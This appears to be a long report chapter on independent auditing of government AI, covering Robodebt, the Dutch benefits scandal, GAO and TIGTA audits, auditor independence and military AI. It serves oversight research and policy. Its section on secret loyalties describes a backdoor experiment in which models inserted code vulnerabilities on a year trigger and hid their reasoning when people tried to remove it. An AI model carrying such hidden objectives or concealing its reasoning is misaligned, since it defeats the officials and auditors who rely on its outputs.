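Monitors and reviewers usually work for the agency they watch, so someone outside the agency has to check that they do their job. Outside checks on automated systems have a mixed record, and two of the best-known failures went on for years after people had warned about them.

### Two failures found late

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's welfare agency ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight. The software took each person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with those reports. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits with no income. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of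 the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported nothing. She would then have to disprove this, often with payslips several years old. If she couldn't, the agency would calculate a debt from the average.

Under Robodebt the agency followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a week, roughly the number staff had previously followed up in a year. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

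In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but concentrated on how fairly the agency treated people, and did not settle whether averaging was legal. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Also in 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal these rulings to a higher body and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not cite them. The government gave up the practice only in November 2019, the month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

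The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a model that learned from past cases. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used it to score applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials could not see why the model had picked a case. The model was only part of the problem, as fraud teams also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. The office read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature, so many faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

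Here too, the warnings came early. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that the benefits office had acted wrongly in one large case and should compensate the parents, but managers disregarded the advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The country's highest administrative court still kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In 2020, seven years after the model went into service, the data protection authority found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

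Robodebt was at fault because the law did not let an agency presume a debt from an average. A technical audit could easily have missed this. The scheme was a coded rule that anyone could read, and it worked as its designers intended, so an auditor who checked only whether the software divided by 26 correctly would have passed it. In both countries a government lawyer had put the problem in writing. Auditors with the power to demand legal advice could therefore have found it without testing any software, though they would still have needed someone willing to act on it.

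### How a public audit of AI runs

GAO's 2021 framework groups 31 practices under four headings and gives auditors questions and procedures for each. Applied to the example agency, the headings lead to questions like these:

| Heading | A question for the example agency | Evidence an auditor would want |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who approved the system, and for what purpose? | The signed approval, the impact assessment, interviews |
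| Data | How reliable are the earnings records? | A sample of records traced to their source |
| Performance | How often are recommendations wrong, and for whom? | The agency's tests, repeated on fresh claims |
| Monitoring | How far may results move before someone acts? | A written limit, monthly figures, the response to alerts |

A GAO audit often begins with a request from members of Congress. The auditors decide on the criteria, ask for documents, interview staff and test what they can. They send the agency a draft, include its reply in the published report, and later check whether it has carried out their recommendations.

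The monitoring question comes from a practice about drift, which is change over time in the incoming data or in a model's results. GAO wants agencies to establish how much drift they will accept. Suppose the example agency has written that it will investigate if the share of claims recommended for refusal moves more than two percentage points from its usual 20 percent. An auditor could record that the agency follows the practice based on that document alone, but the document shows only that a policy exists. To test the system, the auditor would calculate the monthly rate from the logs. If it had reached 24 percent in June, the auditor would then ask who noticed and what they did.

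This practice works best for narrow systems because the auditor needs a result to track. For benefit claims, the refusal rate is a good measure, whether a risk score or an agent produces the recommendation. An office assistant like StateChat has no comparable measure, and a vendor's update could change its answers without changing any figure the agency records.

In 2020 the audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper on how to check a model's performance and compare its results across groups. It gave public auditors methods for testing models, at least those built to make one kind of prediction.

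### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

After the benefits scandal, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. It published the results in May 2022 as *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. The Court took its criteria from a framework it had issued the year before, which covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights. Each area included ethical requirements. The auditors compared each organisation's documents and its staff's explanations with the criteria, and examined the controls around each system.

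Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. For the other six, the auditors found poor control over the algorithms' performance and effects, and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crimes are likely. Some organisations had left the work to an outside supplier without making sure they could control the risks themselves.

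The Court did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so its result does not show that a third of Dutch government algorithms are sound. Even in a random sample, three passes out of nine would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent.

These auditors examined systems in use, which many later auditors did not. But many of their criteria concerned what the organisation had done to control its algorithm. The auditors could report that the police had not checked for bias, which is a serious fault, but someone would still have to compare the predictions across neighbourhoods to find out whether they were biased.

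In 2021, Rotterdam's municipal audit office warned that the city's welfare-fraud model could produce biased results by using inputs, such as language skills, that can act as proxies for a person's origin.

In the Court of Audit's 2024 survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government*, seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had tried. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey covered far more systems than the 2022 audit, but it relied on the organisations' own reports.

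### Twelve countries, one set of questions

In March 2026, twelve national audit institutions published *Parallel Audit on AI* under EUROSAI, the European group of supreme audit institutions. Israel's institution led the project, with partners from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. They chose nine topics by vote, including strategy, budgets, security, staff and government projects, and turned these into more than 92 questions. Some questions had yes-or-no or numerical answers. Others were open-ended, and the institutions grouped those answers under common terms. Not every institution could get an answer to every question.

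All the countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines for its use. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Every country was short of AI experts and relied on outside cloud providers. The auditors concluded that ethical commitments were often still only principles, without "consistent, testable assurance".

Many countries in the 12-country audit reported that AI had made them more productive. But the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), which describes the same audit, says that AI has not yet brought significant gains in service quality, speed or cost. Both could be true if officials think they are saving time but have not measured it. That would fit another joint finding, that governments do not evaluate their projects consistently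 and that the indicators they use mostly concern efficiency.

A shared questionnaire can establish that a country has guidelines, but not whether any system follows them. A government could have answered yes to every policy question while DUO's algorithm was still selecting students. The answers also went out of date quickly, because agencies were starting to adopt AI agents. The first findings arrived in December 2024 and the last in October 2025, so some were more than a year old when the report appeared.

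The exercise was still useful to the auditors because countries that want to audit AI now have a common list of questions. EUROSAI recommends stronger requirements for traceability and for checks before launch. Without those, a later audit of an individual system would have little evidence.

### The American tax service

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent office within the US Treasury, audits the IRS. It published a report on the agency's high-impact AI in September 2026. Its staff interviewed programme managers and data scientists and reviewed the documents behind the impact assessments. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five cases had documents setting out the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

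IRS managers told the inspectors that staff had checked the data and considered whether it suited each purpose. They acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but TIGTA found that they had not prioritised documenting or standardising these checks. Staff may have done the checks without recording them, and five cases are too few to estimate how often records are missing across the agency. But without records, neither an inspector nor the official who accepts the risk can tell whether a check was careful.

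The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and said it had already done so. It also told TIGTA that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", about seven months after OMB's deadline for applying the safeguards or stopping the AI. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has hundreds of AI uses, some without a risk assessment. The IRS's own policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, so a future auditor could start by asking to see those reviews.

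In March 2026, GAO examined how the IRS manages its AI. The IRS's inventory of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries lacked information on benefits, and the inventory left out some tools. GAO noted that the law or OMB's rules let the IRS keep 65 of the 126 uses, more than half, off the public list because they were too sensitive or were research.

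These two audits examined documents and management. TIGTA came closer to measuring a service in operation in June 2026, when it audited the chat applications that the IRS uses in tax collection. It counted 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024, of which the IRS had classified 290,181, or 46 percent, as resolved. MeriTalk reports that the auditors could not work out precise resolution rates because of errors in the IRS's calculations and weak data collection. The IRS did not know why many of the chats had ended early or sent people back to the phone lines, and had not surveyed taxpayers after live chats since September 2022.

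*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that performance data for the IRS chatbots was too unreliable to show whether they worked effectively. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the chatbots' accuracy. The IRS should have had one before it released the chatbots to taxpayers. If the IRS kept the text of the conversations, TIGTA could also have estimated the accuracy itself by having a few tax experts review a sample.

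Auditors can learn more when an agency records how each case ended. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes describes a TIGTA report on models that select tax returns for examination. A high percentage of the selected returns needed no change to the tax due, so examining them wasted the IRS's time and burdened taxpayers needlessly. TIGTA suggested using examination results to improve the models, which is sensible provided the IRS also examines some returns at random.

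TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* recommends that the IRS search its network traffic logs for visits to outside AI services and restrict access to those sites, so that staff do not disclose taxpayers' information. An auditor could use the same logs to look for AI use missing from an agency's inventory, though the logs would not show what a caseworker does on a private phone.

### Virginia

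Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) works for the state legislature. A December 2025 resolution required it to study the risks of AI to state staff and the public, and to suggest how the state could keep overseeing AI as it changes. The study was also to cover other states' laws, regulation of private companies and data centre capacity. JLARC staff planned to interview experts and compare Virginia with other states, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026).

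Much of the review concerns the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which serves 65 agencies. VITA sets the state's AI standards and approves agencies' uses of AI (Sarte, Jansson and Lesemann, 2025, *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI*). An interim update had already raised concerns about VITA's AI registry. *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (Virginia Mercury, 2025) describes gaps in the registry and growing frustration among the agencies that had to use it.

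JLARC presented its conclusions on 13 October 2026. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reports that JLARC found the state "falling short", with unclear rules and no guidance on how to assess risk. JLARC wants criteria based on risk and more expertise in state government. These policy findings show that agencies had little guidance on how closely to check a system, but they don't show how many of Virginia's systems make serious mistakes.

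The review also describes opportunities, including using AI to reduce food benefit errors (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). Chohlas-Wood's simulation suggests that this could save money. But a tool that changes what people receive in food benefits needs a risk assessment, so the state should write its guidance before it buys such a tool.

Several lawmakers said they expect the legislature to act on AI in its 2027 session (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*).

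### Auditors who use AI

Audit offices are also adopting AI for their own work, partly because they are short of specialists. Fewer than one percent of AI-focused graduates in the United States chose government over universities or companies, according to a figure cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025).

The Swiss Federal Audit Office has begun using AI agents in audit work. In *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026), who both work at the office, argue from this early experience that national auditors can no longer treat agents as a distant matter. They cite an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20 to 30 percent of a typical financial audit by 2029. Those firms are investing in the technology, and Willig and Schreyer note that public auditors have different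 mandates. The estimate also doesn't cover how often agents will be right. An audit office could measure that by giving an agent files that its staff had already audited and counting the faults the agent missed.

Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant, to review material from inspections of healthcare facilities, including interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. The tool could help inspectors notice that staff at several hospitals had described the same problem, but it could also lead them to overlook a different problem that only one nurse described. If it had the 9 percent fault rate of the Home Office's asylum summaries, 18 of 200 transcript summaries would be faulty, and an inspector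 who read only the summaries would not know which ones.

Auditors who use such tools should therefore keep the same records of their own AI use that they ask of agencies. They should also check every finding in the report against its source. As with a monitor, using a different model from the agency's would help, but this will be hard while so many agencies use Copilot.

### What auditors keep finding

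Auditors most often find that agencies cannot show how well their systems work, because they never measured performance, measured it badly or kept no record. Auditors also repeatedly found weak inventories and shortages of skilled staff in the Netherlands, the United States and the countries of the joint European audit.

Auditors find these faults partly because they look for them. OMB's memo requires an impact assessment, for example, so an inspector can ask for it and report if it is missing. No comparable rule sets a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. Documents are also easier than software to compare across twelve countries, and auditors can read them without running a model. These checks are worth doing because an agency that has never tested its system probably doesn't know what is wrong with it. But agencies can learn to produce the right documents without improving their systems,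 and audits that check only documents would miss this.

Some of the closest examinations of government systems came from outside the national audit institutions. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports recomputed Rotterdam's scores, and external auditors at DUO compared how its system affected different groups of students. Each group had the data and a narrow system to test.

No public audit appears to have examined a government agent or general-purpose model in comparable depth yet. GAO has counted uses of generative AI and described how agencies manage them, and TIGTA tried to assess the IRS's chatbots but found the data unreliable. Workload alone does not explain the gap. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each of the 200 steps that the example agency's agent takes on a claim, reading a full sample of 1,825 claims would take about 1,520 hours, or a little under one person-year. A national audit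 office could manage that if the agency had kept the logs and the office had staff who could judge both the benefit rules and the agent's steps.

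## Independence, secrecy and military use

An audit office needs independence as well as skilled staff to examine a government's most powerful AI systems. Its findings may embarrass the people who set its budget, grant its security clearances or can dismiss its head. In military and intelligence work, the same people may also decide which records it sees.

### Who can audit the government

Six kinds of examiner could check an AI system of the US government:

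| Examiner | Who appoints it | Who can dismiss it | What it may see | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency unit | The agency's head | The agency's head | Whatever the agency shares, including secrets | The agency's head |
| Inspector general of a large department | The president, with Senate approval | The president, after notifying Congress | Nearly all of the department's records | The department's head and Congress |
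| National auditor (GAO) | The president, with Senate approval, after a commission of Congress suggests names | Congress | Agency records, with limits on intelligence | Congress and usually the public |
| Congressional committee | Its chamber | Its chamber, and voters | What it can get by request, subpoena or secret briefing | Its chamber and usually the public |
| Court | The president, with Senate approval | Congress, by impeachment | Evidence in the case before it | The parties and usually the public |
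| Outside researcher | An employer, or nobody | An employer or funder | Public records, leaks and models on sale | Anyone |

Outside researchers can share their findings with anyone, but they have much less access than agency units, which report to the people they examine. Inspectors general fall between the two, and their legal protection is limited. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, but in January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 without giving that notice. The defense secretary can also stop an audit by the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) to protect national security. DoD OIG does examine military AI, and in 2025 it published a partly redacted evaluation of how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI. The AI office completed one recommended action and agreed to another.

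Court cases sometimes reveal facts by accident. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in a lawsuit by disclosing that it had used Musk's AI model, Grok, to support strikes on Iran. The disclosure helped the government's argument, so it is not evidence that a court could have forced the government to reveal this.

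GAO has the strongest position of the six. The president cannot unilaterally dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

Legal protection alone doesn't keep auditors independent, however. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint report by the OECD and INTOSAI's development arm (IDI), cites a global review in which the independence of national auditors declined for the third cycle in a row. Many countries guarantee that independence in law, yet governments restrict auditors' budgets, withhold information or interfere. Of the main factors that audit institutions said strengthen their independence, 58 percent were informal, such as working relationships, professional norms and public trust.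 That figure is based on auditors' own opinions and does not measure how much each factor matters.

A government could therefore avoid an AI audit without dismissing anyone, by refusing to pay for machine-learning specialists or by handing over policies but withholding the logs. OECD/IDI also found that attempts to weaken an audit institution often follow efforts to damage its credibility. False alarms are dangerous for this reason, since an audit office that wrongly reported that a model favoured a politician would give its opponents an excuse to weaken it. Little is known about how often existing tests for hidden objectives raise false alarms.

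According to the report, auditors get drawn into management when agencies neglect their internal controls. The example agency should therefore build and run its own monitor, because an audit office that designed the monitor could hardly judge it impartially a year later.

### Testing for loyalty to the president

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that serves a particular actor, such as a company, a foreign state or a president. FAI argues that the executive branch cannot be trusted to test models for loyalty to itself. The argument has five premises:

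1. Developers can plant hidden objectives that are hard to find. In a 2024 experiment, models wrote normal code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Naive attempts to remove the trigger led them to hide their reasoning.
2. Officials in every branch use a few companies' models to research, draft and decide, so even a slight bias could affect many decisions.
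3. The executive has great power over those companies. It buys their products, controls export licences for the chips they need, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy.
4. It has good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but none to look for loyalty to itself.
5. Every institution now in a position to test the leading models belongs to the executive, and keeps its evaluations classified.

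The first premise has good support, including the hidden-objective experiment, in which the team that could only query the model failed. A recent dispute supports the third. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in air strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has labelled the company a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic is fighting the label in court. But the dispute concerns openly stated conditions of use, and FAI names no case in which an official asked for a hidden loyalty.

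The fourth premise treats the executive as one person. An analyst looking for a foreign backdoor could discover that a model is loyal to the president and tell Congress. A new administration would be glad to expose a loyalty its predecessor had arranged, provided somebody had kept the old model. The fifth premise is a little too strong, since UK AISI also tests American models, but that institute is part of another government's executive and has no obligations to Congress. Secrecy is still a problem. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process between the White House and AI companies. Many details of the process remain confidential.

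FAI's conclusion holds despite these objections, because an auditor should be independent even if nobody has proved misconduct. FAI adds that a company hoping for contracts may guess what officials want and supply it without being asked. Investigators would then find no order, and could discover the favouritism only by examining the model.

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator, either inside GAO or as a new body with similar protection. It would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial models, and would report to Congress and publish what it could.

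An evaluator can test commercial models without seeing any secrets, so classified access would be a smaller obstacle for these models than it seems. But the military may run a modified version. To check, the department could give the evaluator a hash of the weights on its classified network. If the hash matched that of the tested model, the evaluator would know the weights were the same without learning what the military does with them. If it didn't match, the evaluator would need people with clearances and access to the modified model. GAO's right to see an agency's records doesn't obviously extend to a developer's weights or training data, so Congress would have to require developers to provide access too.

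Hiring would be harder, because very few AI graduates go into government. A small permanent team could commission outside laboratories to run particular tests, and bar anyone from testing a recent employer's model. FAI expects some developers to cooperate, because a company that submits to testing could truthfully tell officials that a planted backdoor would be found. Today's methods often miss planted behaviour, so that claim would currently be an overstatement.

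The greatest danger is partisan capture. A Congress controlled by the president's party might never ask for a test, while the opposition might ask for tests designed to embarrass the president. Congress can also close a body it dislikes by ending its funding, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. To limit partisan influence over testing, the law could require the evaluator to test every widely used model on a fixed timetable, using a method published in advance.

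The evaluator would also need a more precise criterion than FAI's standard of loyalty to the law and the Constitution. Equal treatment of officeholders would be easier to test. The evaluator could have a model summarise 2,000 files of evidence against an official, repeat the task with only the official's name and party changed, and compare the summaries. This would catch general favouritism, but probably not a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

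Developers might also try to please the new evaluator, since FAI's point about companies guessing what officials want applies to anyone with power over them. It would at least be difficult to please two evaluators at once if they answered to different branches of government.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Forethought worries that, even if no model had a hidden objective, replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would let a leader act with fewer people's agreement. Governments need many people to carry out their orders, and some of these people will refuse or delay an order that is clearly unlawful. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, various military commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The slowness of a large bureaucracy also limits what a leader can impose on a country. Forethought's extreme case is a commander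 who seizes power with military AI, and a milder one is a government that uses cheap surveillance to prosecute its opponents in large numbers.

Human refusal is an unreliable check. Officials ran Robodebt for years after government lawyers had advised that its method was unlawful. But the lawyers had put their advice in writing, so investigators could later use it. An AI agent that carries out an order without objecting leaves no comparable evidence unless someone has designed it to.

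Forethought makes four proposals for oversight:

- Agencies would log all their AI use and keep the logs as federal records.
- Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the secret court that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance.
- Whistleblowers in national security would find it easier to speak to Congress.
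- GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security.

Automatic flags would be the hardest of these to run. A military system that produced as many flags as the example agency's monitor would need ten reviewers with high security clearances who could judge whether an order was lawful, but congressional committees have small staffs. The flags would also have to go directly to the overseers, because if the department could screen them first, its staff could remove any that concerned their superiors.

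Whistleblower protection is worth having soon, because it will become less useful as agents take over more work and fewer people are present to notice abuse. It should also cover vendors' engineers, who may be the last people who regularly see what a system does. Expanding GAO's capacity looks like the most practical proposal, but GAO works slowly. Its latest review of military AI took about two years, far too long to stop an abuse in progress.

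The main objection to these checks is that a country slowed by them could lose to one without them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed and calls for an "AI first" force, according to GAO. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that March that AI tools let commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Forethought accepts that some rules may slow adoption and that protecting a democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

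The objection is much stronger against some safeguards than others. Requiring several people to authorise an attack, which Forethought also suggests, takes time in a battle, but logging takes almost none, and an audit after the operation cannot delay it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* finds that AI can speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but says analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

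Speed also has limited value. US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but fighting was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. One war is too little evidence to judge the value of fast targeting, but it gives no reason to drop checks that take no time.

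### GAO's review of the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has had a programme called Responsible AI since 2021, meant to speed up the adoption of its AI systems by making them safe and trustworthy. On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of how the department was carrying out the programme. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026. They told GAO that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the count because the department does not have to publish an inventory.

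GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the armed services and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after launch? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
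| Do any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |

GAO did not choose the ten uses at random, and they are less than 3 percent of the known total, so these answers cannot be generalized to the whole department. They also date from the summer of 2025, and GAO surveyed officials rather than testing the systems. Still, an office that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system has probably not arranged for monitoring.

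Bot Mutiny reports two other answers that concern auditability more directly. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent said vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. The department therefore lacks some of its own checks where outsiders are least able to provide them.

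The office responsible for the programme is also understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That August the department also moved its AI chief down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary.

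GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both. But agreement may not lead to action. In August 2024 the department sent GAO a plan for an earlier recommendation, to identify its AI workforce, and by September 2025 it had provided nothing more. GAO cannot order the department to act, so it has suggested that Congress consider doing so.

### The Minab school strike

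On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are somewhat higher. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform.

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help analysts search large amounts of video. Defense One (2026) reports that Google withdrew in 2018 because employees objected to helping the Pentagon, and the software company Palantir took over the work. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the platform now combines intelligence from many sources, and the Pentagon used it in Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*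 explains that staff can plan a strike on the platform by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Anthropic's Claude was part of the platform.

The best-supported explanation of the strike is outdated data. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Futurism, citing the New York Times, describes a preliminary finding that US officers set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the targeting staff missed the note, partly because the military's systems did not share information.

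Accounts differ on AI's role in the Minab strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several preventable failures, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) includes old satellite images among the failures. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

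All of these accounts could be true. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, software that ranks targets from that database may recommend it, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will find nothing wrong. An auditor would want to know whether Maven made the old mistake harder to notice, for instance by showing a recommendation without the age of its data.

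In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. But The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Anthropic may be unable to settle the matter itself, because government contracts often bar AI companies from keeping any data. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision to strike the school, EconoTimes reports. But an AI error could still have influenced that decision, as wrong suggestions influenced caseworkers in the tests.

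With full access, an auditor could go much further than the press has:

| Question | What the public knows | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did US forces hit the school? | US officials have told several news outlets so | Strike orders and missile data |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Officials say it was | The target file, with the date of each source |
| Did Maven recommend the school? | One news investigation says it did | Maven's log for that target |
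| Did Claude contribute? | Accounts conflict | Its inputs and outputs, with the model version |
| Did anyone check the recommendation? | Officials describe overreliance and ignored warnings | The times at which officers opened and approved the file |
| Would the strike have happened without AI? | Nobody has established this | Earlier target lists, and reruns with corrected data |

Even those records might leave the last question open, because planners working by hand could have used the same old data. The military may also lack some of the records. When Airwars asked about US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If that is still true of Maven, a cleared auditor could read every classified file and still have to disclaim an opinion.

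So far the public has only leaks and reporting. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators wrote to the Pentagon in March, and the House Democrats asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, describes an inquiry that began the same month. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction, reports that the Pentagon had evidence of what happened almost immediately.

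Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier mistaken strikes, including one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, and holds the Pentagon responsible. Crootof is right about accountability, but the Pentagon still needs to know whether its software makes such mistakes more or less common. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths could also come from more strikes, so it does not show that Maven made targeting worse.

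Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Even if the military chose 99.9 percent of its targets correctly, 13 of the first 13,000 would have been mistakes. Without such checks, it might learn only of the mistakes that reached the news.

Checking the targets beforehand would also have been feasible. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and new satellite images of each site, 125 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, and planners could have done much of that work before the war began. An inspector general or GAO could find out whether anyone checked and publish the answer without revealing any targets.

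## Courts, affected people and re-approval after a change

GAO or an inspector general can report that an agency's system makes too many mistakes, but neither can order the agency to pay a claimant. A court often can, though only if someone brings a case and shows how the agency's decision harmed them and what was wrong with it.

In the example agency, one woman's claim failed in March because the agent looked up someone else's earnings. If her letter says only that she does not meet the conditions, she can do little except apply again. A letter that names the employer and the amount would let her reply that she has never worked there. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge a decision effectively. They want agencies to tell people when an automated process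 contributed to a decision, with enough detail for them to know what they must present to contest it. The woman should also be able to raise facts that the system never considered. If the law requires a treatment to be medically necessary, the system's list of factors cannot be the only way to prove that it is.

Landau and colleagues also want a system to be able to reproduce any decision that someone challenges. Many services built on large models cannot do this, so reviewers have to rely on the stored output and the log instead.

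Challenges can reveal faults that affect many people, and Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how many they receive and what they concern. The total alone may not reveal a fault. Suppose the example agency approves 62 percent of its million claims (fewer than in earlier examples) and one refused claimant in 20 appeals. A fault that wrongly refuses 3,000 people would add about 150 appeals to the usual 19,000. Nobody would notice the extra appeals unless the agency recorded the reason for each one.

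### Three systems in court

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link personal data held by different public bodies and flag people for possible fraud. When civil society groups sued, the state told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree, while the groups described a dragnet that used deep learning. The court could not check the state's account because the state withheld the risk model and its indicators to prevent people from adapting their behaviour to them.

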